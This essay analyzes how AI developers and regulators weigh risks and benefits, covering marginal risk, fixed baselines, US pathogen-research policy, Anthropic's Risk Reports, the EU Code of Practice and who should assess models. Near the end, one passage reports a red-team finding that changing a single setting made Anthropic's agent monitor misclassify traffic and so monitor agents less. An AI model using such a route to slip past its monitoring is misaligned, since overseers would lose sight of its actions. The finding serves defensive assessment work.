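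A simple invented model shows when the argument works. Four companies each serve a quarter of all users. Three have weak safeguards, and each adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster. The fourth has strong safeguards and adds only 0.5. The total is 6.5 points. If the fourth company withdraws its model, the result depends on *s*, the share of its users who move to the other three:

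total risk = 6 + 2*s*

The risk rises to 8 points if everyone switches and falls to 6 if everyone waits. Withdrawal raises the risk only if more than a quarter of users switch.

The argument therefore requires the company to be clearly safer than its rivals. If its safeguards were as weak as theirs, its withdrawal couldn't increase the risk even if every user switched to them. The argument also supports staying in the market better than it supports lowering safeguards. If the fourth company copied its rivals, the total would be 8, as bad as if it had lost all its users. Loosening its safeguards partway could help if they were driving users away. If it then added 1 point instead of 0.5 and kept everyone, the total would be 7, which would be an improvement only if more than a third of its users would otherwise have left for careless rivals.

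The model leaves out how companies affect each other. Anthropic defines marginal analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but it may be partly responsible for some of those risks. According to thezvi, Anthropic speeds up its rivals because they distill its models, use Claude in their own development, learn from research that leaks out, and work harder when they are behind. If the fourth company's work raised each rival's contribution from 1.5 points to 2, its withdrawal might eventually bring the total down to 6 (4 × 1.5), even if all its users switched.

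Williams and Freund think the collective-action problem is real. They disliked the new policy at first, especially the loss of the promise to pause, but later viewed it more favorably. They doubted Anthropic would have kept the promise. A company with a burdensome promise and an escape clause is tempted to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

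They still see drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and a report in which a company admits high risk is unlikely to get the same reaction. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without also being more open. Williams and Freund also point out that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation.

### Ten small steps

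Marginal reasoning can approve every step towards a result that nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose ten releases each raise the total risk by 10%:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

If the chance of a disaster was 1% a year before the first release, it is about 2.6% after the tenth. Each company can truthfully say that its release changed little. Critics compare this to a ratchet, a mechanism that turns only one way, because each release becomes part of "what already exists" when somebody assesses the next one. DeepSeek's reference models could shift in the same way.

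A company's own products can raise the baseline risk. In the hospital example, the gang's chance is 5% today only because the company sells its current model. The company could withdraw that model, so it can't reasonably treat the risk as unavoidable.

Safeguards can weaken too. If three companies had filters that stopped 95%, 90% and 60% of attacks, and the first two only had to be more protective than the third, both could drop to 61%. The first company would then let through 39% of attacks instead of 5%, almost eight times as many. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a single drop that large, but a series of small adjustments could add up to the same drop.

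Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that no single company can stop the risk from rising. If one of the ten had held back, the risk would still have reached about 2.4 times its original level (1.1⁹). The calculation also leaves out defense. If people used each new model to fix flaws and cut the risk by 10% before the next release, the risk after ten rounds would be about 10% lower than at the start (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). And if developers can change how large the risks are, as Amodei argues, a careful company that drops out gives up its chance to reduce them.

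The point about defense is good, but somebody has to measure the improvement instead of assuming it, and so far patches have been slow. One company can't do much alone, which is a reason for rules that bind all ten companies, but it doesn't make the tenth release any safer.

### Fixed baselines and ceilings

Companies could fix this by measuring every release against the same year, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in some of their biology thresholds. The tenth company would then have to report that risk had risen 2.6-fold since that year, not just 10% over what already existed. A fixed baseline gets harder to use over time, because researchers will struggle to find volunteers who have never worked with modern AI. It also doesn't show whether withholding the tenth model would help anybody. Companies should therefore report the increase in risk over both the fixed baseline and what already exists.

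A ceiling on total risk would stop the risk from rising past an agreed level. If the companies set the ceiling at 2% a year, and the risk started at 1% and grew by a tenth with each release, seven releases would keep it below the ceiling (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), but an eighth would not (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The eighth company would have to improve its safeguards before releasing, or persuade the others to improve theirs.

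Estimates of total risk are so rough that companies could argue for months about whether it was 1.5% or 3%. A ceiling could also encourage a race, because companies that released early would use up the allowed risk. Someone would have to divide that risk fairly among companies and enforce the limit. Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers, and OpenAI has called for developers to act collectively, combined with government intervention.

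A company can adopt two simpler rules without waiting for any of that. It can leave its own models out of the baseline, and count a rival's model only once attackers can get it. Under these rules, no company could justify going first by arguing that its model adds little to the existing risk.

Suppose the gang's best option today, without the company's current model, would give it a 4% chance of success. The repair model would add four points, so the company couldn't launch it under the two-point limit. If the rival released its model in six months as expected, the repair model would add only one point and could pass, even though the hospital would still face an 8% chance that the gang's attack succeeded.

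## Weighing the remaining risk against the benefit

However careful the company is, its safeguards will leave some risk, and somebody has to decide whether that much risk is acceptable. Better estimates don't settle this, because two people can agree that the repair model will lead to three deaths a year and still disagree about launching it.

### Four standards

Suppose the company offers the repair model to vetted defenders. In an average year, attackers who get hold of it cause three deaths, and the repairs prevent 12. Four common standards give different answers:

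1. A fixed ceiling on expected harm. The company may go ahead if expected harm stays below a limit chosen beforehand. If the limit is five deaths a year, the launch passes.
2. Risk as low as reasonably practicable. The company has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose a manual review of risky requests would cost $2 million a year and prevent one of the deaths. US regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the launch fails until the company adds the review.
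3. Benefits that outweigh the risks. Twelve is more than three, so the launch passes.
4. Consent or fair distribution. The people exposed to the risk have to agree to it, or at least get a fair share of the benefit. If large hospitals install the patches and small ones don't, the 12 people saved will mostly be patients of large hospitals and the three victims patients of small ones. The launch fails.

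Each standard also gets some cases badly wrong. A ceiling on harm ignores benefits. For example, a limit of five deaths a year would allow a model that causes four and only writes party invitations, but forbid one that causes six and prevents 500.

"Reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. This rule works badly when no affordable precaution helps much. A company could take every practicable precaution with a model that designs pandemic viruses and still expect thousands of deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines the rule with an upper limit on risk, and suggests a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

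Comparing total benefits with total risks goes wrong when the people who gain aren't the people who lose. If a launch saved banks $500 million and cost small clinics $400 million, the net benefit would be $100 million, but the clinics would have good reason to object unless somebody compensated them.

Consent works for a drug trial with 200 volunteers, but nobody can ask everyone who might one day be a patient in a hospital that a gang attacks. If each of them had a veto, a single refusal could block almost any technology. Fair distribution of risk is easier to apply, but a strict version can leave everybody worse off. Under a rule of equal risk, a 5% chance of attack at every hospital would rank above a 1% chance at large hospitals and a 3% chance at small ones.

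An assessor can use the standards together, with a ceiling to rule out the worst cases and a comparison with the benefits to rule out the pointless ones. The company can then keep adding safeguards until the next one isn't worth its cost. In the example, it could also pay people to install patches at small hospitals, which would make the launch fairer and probably prevent some of the deaths.

### Ten deaths or a small chance of a million

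Expected harm can hide a large difference between two methods. In this invented case, both have the same expected harm and the same benefit:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Ten small attacks a year, with one death in each | A 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths prevented a year | 30 | 30 |
| Net expected result | 20 lives saved | 20 lives saved |
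| Yearly chance of more than 100,000 deaths | Practically zero | 1 in 100,000 |
| Passes a catastrophe ceiling of 1 in a million? | Yes | No |

The catastrophe ceiling in the last row limits the probability of a very large disaster, whatever the average harm. It differs from expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Under expected value, ten certain deaths count the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths, but only the chance of a million deaths counts toward the ceiling.

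A good reason to treat the methods differently is that people can learn from Method A's harm. After a year the company will have seen about ten deaths, and it can improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. With Method B, it will almost certainly see no deaths in that time. Method B's safety record will look better than Method A's until the pandemic, when it will be too late to learn. A million deaths at once would also overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths. A careful expected-value calculation would include these, but assessors can easily leave them out.

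However, forbidding Method B because of the ceiling gives up 20 expected lives a year. The cutoff is also arbitrary. A third method with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 99,000 people would be allowed, although its expected harm is 99 deaths a year.

### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose experts put the yearly chance of Method B's pandemic at 1 in 100,000, but think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood something and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The average probability is then:

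0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

Expected deaths rise from 10 to 109 a year, so a net gain of 20 lives becomes a net loss of 79. The result now depends almost entirely on the 10% doubt, which is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

A catastrophe ceiling has a similar problem. If new safeguards lowered the experts' best guess to 1 in 2 million, Method B would seem to pass. But if the experts still had the same 10% doubt, the average would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times over the limit. Anyone who sets a ceiling has to say whether it applies to the best guess, the average or a cautious estimate.

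It can help to calculate how likely the disaster would have to be to change the verdict. Method B prevents 30 deaths a year, so its expected harm and benefit are equal if the disaster has a 3 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The company would only have to show that the true probability is lower, but to be 95% confident of that from the track record alone, it would need about 100,000 years without a pandemic (0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

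Assessors therefore break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did this for new kinds of biological weapons, and thezvi reports the estimates. Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and, if it did, a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody would release the weapon, on purpose or by accident.

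For ten such groups, multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 20,000 per decade and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 50, which matches the range thezvi quotes from the report. If both ends are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 100, and an expected-value calculation should use that figure. Using the geometric mean instead would give 1 in 1,000, which is ten times lower.

thezvi thinks even the high figures are too low, given how often governments have pursued such weapons and how often pathogens have escaped from laboratories. He also warns against treating the top of a range as the worst case when the whole range is uncertain. On the other hand, the estimate covers the whole danger from such weapons, and a company is responsible only for the part its models add.

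Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI as a whole. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Using one of these numbers in a calculation about the repair recipe would only make the result look more precise than it is.

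### How the United States reviews pathogen research

Biologists faced this problem years before AI developers did. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, infects new species or causes worse disease. They hope to prevent pandemics by predicting how the pathogen might evolve and preparing vaccines, but a laboratory accident could start one.

The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for deciding which projects to fund. A project that was likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen had to meet eight criteria:

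1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic, since there would otherwise be little reason to prepare for it.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution are able and committed to work safely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
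6. The researchers expect to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The fourth criterion, about safer methods, is the most useful for AI because reviewers can often tell which of two methods is safer without knowing how dangerous either one is. For example, scientists can sometimes study how a virus enters cells by putting its surface proteins on a harmless virus instead of working with the original virus.

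Suppose the company could train a different repair model, which writes patches only for flaws that people have already found. It would prevent 90% as many deaths and be much less useful to attackers:

| | Deaths prevented | Deaths from attacks | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair recipe | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Patches for known flaws only | 10.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 |

The safer model is better than the repair recipe, because the recipe's additional repairs would prevent 1.2 more deaths than the safer model, while its additional attacks would cause 2.5 more. The recipe's benefits still outweigh its risks, so it would pass if the company compared it only with doing nothing.

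Read literally, the 2017 wording wouldn't cover this, because the safer model isn't "equally" effective. A company should ask whether the extra benefit of the riskier method justifies its extra risk. It also matters who defines the question, because an applicant who wants to do a dangerous experiment has a reason to define it narrowly. There may be no way to learn whether one particular virus can spread through the air after certain mutations except by making the virus, but there are many safer ways to help prepare for influenza.

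### From case-by-case review to a ban

In May 2024, the government published a policy that was due to replace the 2017 framework on May 6, 2025. The day before that, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research and called for another replacement. In June 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued instructions on terminating or suspending dangerous projects, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

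The White House approved the new policy on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that the definition covers, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. A federal board will review proposals that might meet this definition and advise the funding agency.

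For these kinds of research, the U.S. government has replaced case-by-case weighing with a general judgment. In the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it concludes that there are clear cases where the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". A scientist whose project clearly falls under the ban can no longer justify it by showing that no safer method exists.

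Under a ban, reviewers don't have to estimate a tiny probability for each project, and an enthusiastic applicant can't talk them into an exception. But a ban works only if people can tell what it forbids. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a move from limited lists of pathogens to judging research by its potential consequences. A list misses new threats, as Pannu and colleagues point out, but a scientist can at least check whether a microbe is on it.

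Early evidence suggests the boundary is unclear. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told the magazine that the new policy could prove too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

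The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training. According to its text, the policy doesn't ban developing essential medical products. How much useful work it stops will depend on how agencies apply it, and they weren't due to start until mid-November.

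### Where the comparison with AI breaks

The comparison holds for the basic structure of the decision. In both fields, most work is harmless, a small part could cause a disaster, the same knowledge can help people prevent one or start one, and nobody can take back a published method. Pannu and colleagues, who think AI evaluators should learn from the biologists, want regulators to "use a scalpel rather than an ax", and the suspended tuberculosis projects are a good argument for that.

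The comparison with pathogen research is weaker when it comes to funding. The US government pays for much of the country's pathogen research, so it can stop a project by refusing money, but private investors pay for most frontier AI. Even in biology, the new policy doesn't yet cover privately funded work, although officials will explore ways to manage the risks of that work.

A pathogen experiment also has a fairly specific purpose, so reviewers can ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. A training method can improve thousands of uses at once. For a general coding model, reviewers would have to ask whether a safer method would serve programmers, hospitals and everyone else equally well, and the answer will probably differ between groups. The repair recipe is easier to judge because it has one main use.

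An enhanced virus can escape from one laboratory and infect people worldwide, whereas an AI model can spread because a company chooses to release it, which may give millions of people access within a day. Good containment therefore solves most of the problem for a pathogen, but for a commercial model it helps only until release.

The government treats the fields differently. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials chose not to prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI. An interagency group will monitor it instead. This avoids banning a lot of useful work, but a group that only monitors may not find a problem until after somebody has published the model.

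### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

AI companies have started to write down how they weigh risks against benefits. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to state in each Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and if so, why.

In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as low for each threat it prioritized. It determined that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. The determination is two sentences long and has no numbers.

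The report lists three kinds of benefit that depend on Anthropic being a leading developer. The company can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as life sciences and healthcare. It can make safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy, and it can inform governments and the public about what AI can do. Anthropic rightly counts only what it adds beyond the benefits of the industry as a whole.

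The third standard requires the benefits to outweigh the risks, but Anthropic hardly had to weigh them, because almost any benefit is enough if the risks are low. Anthropic acknowledges that the list of benefits may matter more as the risks rise, but the determination doesn't specify a level of risk at which the answer would change.

Anthropic also treats its influence on other companies inconsistently. It counts their copying of its safety practices as a benefit, but its "low" ratings leave out the possibility that its work helps them build dangerous models sooner, which it finds hard to analyze. Anthropic has a reason for caution, since faster progress could reduce some risks, for instance by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. But it could have shown how its verdict would change if faster progress were harmful.

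The ratings were less reliable than they looked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a low risk. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to measure further improvement, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic also discovered that it had left its biological-weapons filters off for almost a year in about 133 million exchanges with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic revised the February rating as a result.

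In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. thezvi sees both sides of the argument but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about it.

A determination about the whole company is also too broad to help with most decisions. Anthropic's overall benefits could easily outweigh its overall risks even if one training method did more harm than good. To judge the repair recipe, the company would need a separate determination that weighed the recipe's benefits against its risks.

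### Tiers and safety margins in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. To decide that, a company has to:

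1. define tiers for each risk, based on the model's capabilities and, if useful, on its behavior or on estimates of risk;
2. make the tiers measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached;
3. explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why that keeps them acceptable;
4. add a safety margin.

The company can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

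The safety margin has to allow for three possibilities: the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may not have brought out everything it can do, and the safeguards may fail. For example, suppose the company decides that a score of 60 on a hacking test would be unacceptable under its current safeguards, and the repair model scores 50. If better elicitation could add 5 points and a new harness 8, the company should treat the model's score as 63. It would then have to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

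That is better than treating the test result as exact, and it deals with uncertainty more directly than Anthropic's determination does. But the code doesn't set a number for the margin, so a company that allowed 3 points for elicitation and 4 for the harness would get 57 and pass.

The code's tiers set an upper limit on risk, so a company can't excuse a model in an unacceptable tier just by pointing to its benefits. But the tiers don't help anyone choose between two acceptable models when one is much more useful, or notice that a safer method would have done nearly as well.

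### The cost of refusing

Refusing a useful method can also harm people, but they usually never find out that the refusal affected them. If the repair model helps a gang attack a hospital, journalists will report it, but nobody will blame the company for cancelling the model if a gang exploits a flaw the model would have fixed. Companies and regulators can therefore come to see refusal as harmless.

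Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives some idea of what people might lose. With Claude, the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee turned clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These are the company's own examples, and it had an incentive to choose impressive ones. They also don't show what would be lost by refusing the next training method, since existing models can already do this work.

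An assessor should count only the benefits that a method adds, as with marginal risk. Suppose the company's current model would already prevent seven of the 12 deaths and cause one of the three. Refusing the repair recipe would then lead to five deaths a year and prevent two, a net increase of three. If hospitals installed only half as many of the additional patches as the company expected, refusal would lead to 2.5 deaths and prevent two, so the decision would be close. The backlog in the Glasswing ledger is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

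Safeguards, like refusals, can prevent useful work. In February, Anthropic aimed its strongest biological filters at known kinds of weapons. It considered extending them to everything that might help an expert team develop a new kind, but thought this could seriously slow useful research in the life sciences. Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of making the risk from new weapons very low would do more good than harm. A virologist would probably agree, but someone more worried about a pandemic might accept losing a lot of research to prevent one.

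Refusal can even increase the chance of a catastrophe. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports experts' concern that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the world less prepared for outbreaks. Suppose a natural pandemic that kills a million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and Method B helps scientists develop vaccines that reduce this chance to 0.99%. That reduction of 1 in 10,000 is ten times the 1 in 100,000 that the method adds. A ceiling that counted only the added danger would forbid Method B and leave people more likely to die in a pandemic.

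This argument is easy to abuse, because almost any biology project might help with vaccines someday. A company that uses it should have evidence for the reduction in risk that is at least as good as its evidence for the added risk. It should also check whether a safer method could help produce the same vaccines.

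## Who makes the judgement

Two assessors can read the same test results for the repair recipe and reach opposite verdicts. A reliable assessor knows the system well, gains nothing from its sale, and can stop the sale. Hardly anyone meets all three conditions. The engineers who trained the model know the most about it, but many of them own shares in the company. A professor of computer security may have no money at stake, but she hasn't seen the training records, and the company can ignore her.

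In an invented example, companies propose 100 methods, 20 of which are too dangerous to use. No assessor ever rejects a safe one:

| Who decides | Dangerous methods stopped | Dangerous share of the methods that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders with no stake, who recognize 90% of the dangerous ones | 18 | 2 of 82 (2%) |
| Insiders who recognize 90% but talk themselves out of half their objections | 9 | 11 of 91 (12%) |
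| Outsiders with less access, who recognize 50% | 10 | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| The same outsiders, when companies ignore half their objections | 5 | 15 of 95 (16%) |

With these numbers, well-informed people who want to sell the product do about as badly as impartial people who can't see enough of it. Real assessors differ in similar ways:

| | Knowledge of the system | Independence from its sale | Power to stop it |
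|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The most | The least | Complete, if it is willing to use it |
| Outside reviewers | Whatever the company lets them see | Partial, if the company picks them | Usually none, though they may be able to publish |
| A government | Depends on its access and its experts | No sales income, but political and military interests | Can block a sale or an export |
| A court, after harm | Can compel evidence, slowly | High | Can order changes and payments, too late for the first victims |

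A committee inside a company, such as the one that approves DeepSeek's riskier open releases, belongs in the first row.

### What companies promise

Most of these judgments are still self-assessments that companies make under their own safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 of these frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a reason for every score.

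Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%:

| Area | What it covers | Best existing commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment | Safeguards and continued monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 47% | 16% |
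| Analysis and evaluation | How much risk to tolerate, and how to measure it | 39% | 17% |

The totals are low partly because the companies are being compared with nuclear engineering, which has had decades to develop its methods. The 54% reflects worse on the companies, because each commitment that counts toward it had already been made by at least one competitor. The gap is widest in governance, where a company can improve without a scientific breakthrough, for example by immediately appointing a risk officer. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

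Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most said almost nothing about searching for dangers outside their chosen categories. Many used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, without testing whether the commitments were good or whether the companies kept them. A careless company with a well-written document could therefore score higher than a careful company with a short one. Some of the scores are also out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

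Still, California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise very little, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something.

### Reviewers chosen by the company

A company can ask outsiders to check its reasoning. Anthropic calls its version an experiment, because there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this kind of review. Under its current policy, reviewers of its Risk Reports must:

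- have experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead;
- have good reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them;
- have no financial interest in Anthropic, and no family members, partners or housemates there.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers then see the report with almost nothing blacked out, and Anthropic asks them to publish written comments within 30 days. They comment on the evidence, the reasoning, and whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it withheld from the public. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise criticize the report and how Anthropic treated them.

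These are good rules, but Anthropic rarely has to use them. It must arrange a full review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and so much of the report is hidden that a public reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

The comments may also come too late. Reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, normally after the company's executives have approved it. Anthropic wants to complete reviews earlier, but for now customers could be using a model before reviewers have finished reading the report on it.

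Reviewers are also judging a document that the company wrote. They are more likely to notice a bad argument in it than a missing fact. If the company wrote in its report on the repair model that a filter stopped 95% of attacks, a reviewer could ask how it measured that. She probably wouldn't think to ask whether somebody had left the filter off for contractors, as Anthropic did for almost a year.

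### Assessors inside the company

To find facts like that, an assessor has to look at the systems themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, usually in the company's own offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories.

The best evidence for the idea comes from a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send questions to a model would almost certainly have missed it.

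Working on site doesn't guarantee enough access, though. During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend much more than a short visit:

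1. Assessors examine at least three things: how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned.
2. They get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company has to explain any refusal.
3. They work continuously, and investigate further after serious incidents.
4. They publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company may remove sensitive details, but the assessors keep editorial control and tell readers if the missing parts matter to their conclusions.
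5. A named senior employee is responsible for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

In the invented example, suppose these assessors checked the 91 methods that the biased insiders approved and caught half of the 11 dangerous ones. About 5.5 of the 85.5 methods still approved would be dangerous, or 6%, compared with 12% without the check. This works only if the company acts on the assessors' findings and the assessors don't share the insiders' blind spots. Assessors who spend a year alongside the staff may come to see things the same way.

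Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate to invite assessors, because a court may order them to hand over the assessors' reports. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. When assessment is voluntary, companies that allow it can therefore take on a legal risk that more closed companies avoid, which is a good argument for making it compulsory. Illinois has moved towards this by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its frontier AI law.

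To reassure companies, the paper suggests that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. This seems like a mistake, because if developers withdrew whenever the findings were bad, the public would see mostly good reports and learn very little from them.

### Testing the person who signs

Someone has to read the evidence and decide. A safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI can now write a convincing one that nobody at the company fully understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the decision-maker's understanding as well as the document.

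The decision-maker writes a statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and how the company has framed that decision. The framing matters because a choice between "launch" and "cancel" may leave out a better option, such as launching only to defenders. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether it matters.

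For each subject, they have to show five abilities. For the repair recipe, an examiner might ask the chief executive:

| Ability | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why should the red team's results apply to real attackers? |
| Reason | If the filter failed tonight, what else would stop a five-hour attack? |
| Predict | What happens to uplift if the safeguards slow attackers by a factor of 2 instead of 3? |
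| Challenge | Which step of the safety argument is the weakest? |
| Revise | What evidence would make you withdraw the model? |

An executive who had understood the earlier safety case would know that a factor of 2 puts the model over its limit.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a scenario in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. Asking what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to change the safety argument and even the system. They showed that people can devise tests of this understanding, but nobody has taken one yet, so it is unknown whether those who pass make better decisions.

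A perfect score wouldn't make an executive impartial either. The chief executive might understand exactly how dangerous the repair model is and still launch it because the company needs the money. But if she had written down in her answers what would make her withdraw the model, the board could later hold her to it.

### Power without published criteria

Unlike these reviewers, a government can force a company to withdraw a model. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1.

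Earlier in June, an executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, while disclaiming any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finalized it in early August but declined to publish it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* takes a similar view of the June events, because the government also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6.

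In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner also describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The company behind the repair recipe couldn't tell from any public document whether it needed to submit its model. If officials approved a rival's model and held up this one, outsiders couldn't check whether they had applied the same standard.

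Officials might have a good reason to keep their test questions secret, since companies could otherwise train models to pass, but that doesn't explain why they hide the list of models that need testing. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

Critics of the June order disagreed about whether it was too strong or too weak. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking process. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it laid useful foundations but should have been mandatory. A law with public criteria, binding on every large developer, could satisfy both.

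The June episode also shows that a powerful government can ask the wrong question. Export controls determine who may receive a product. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5. Such a ban would prevent a Canadian hospital from using the repair model but wouldn't stop a criminal in Ohio from using it.

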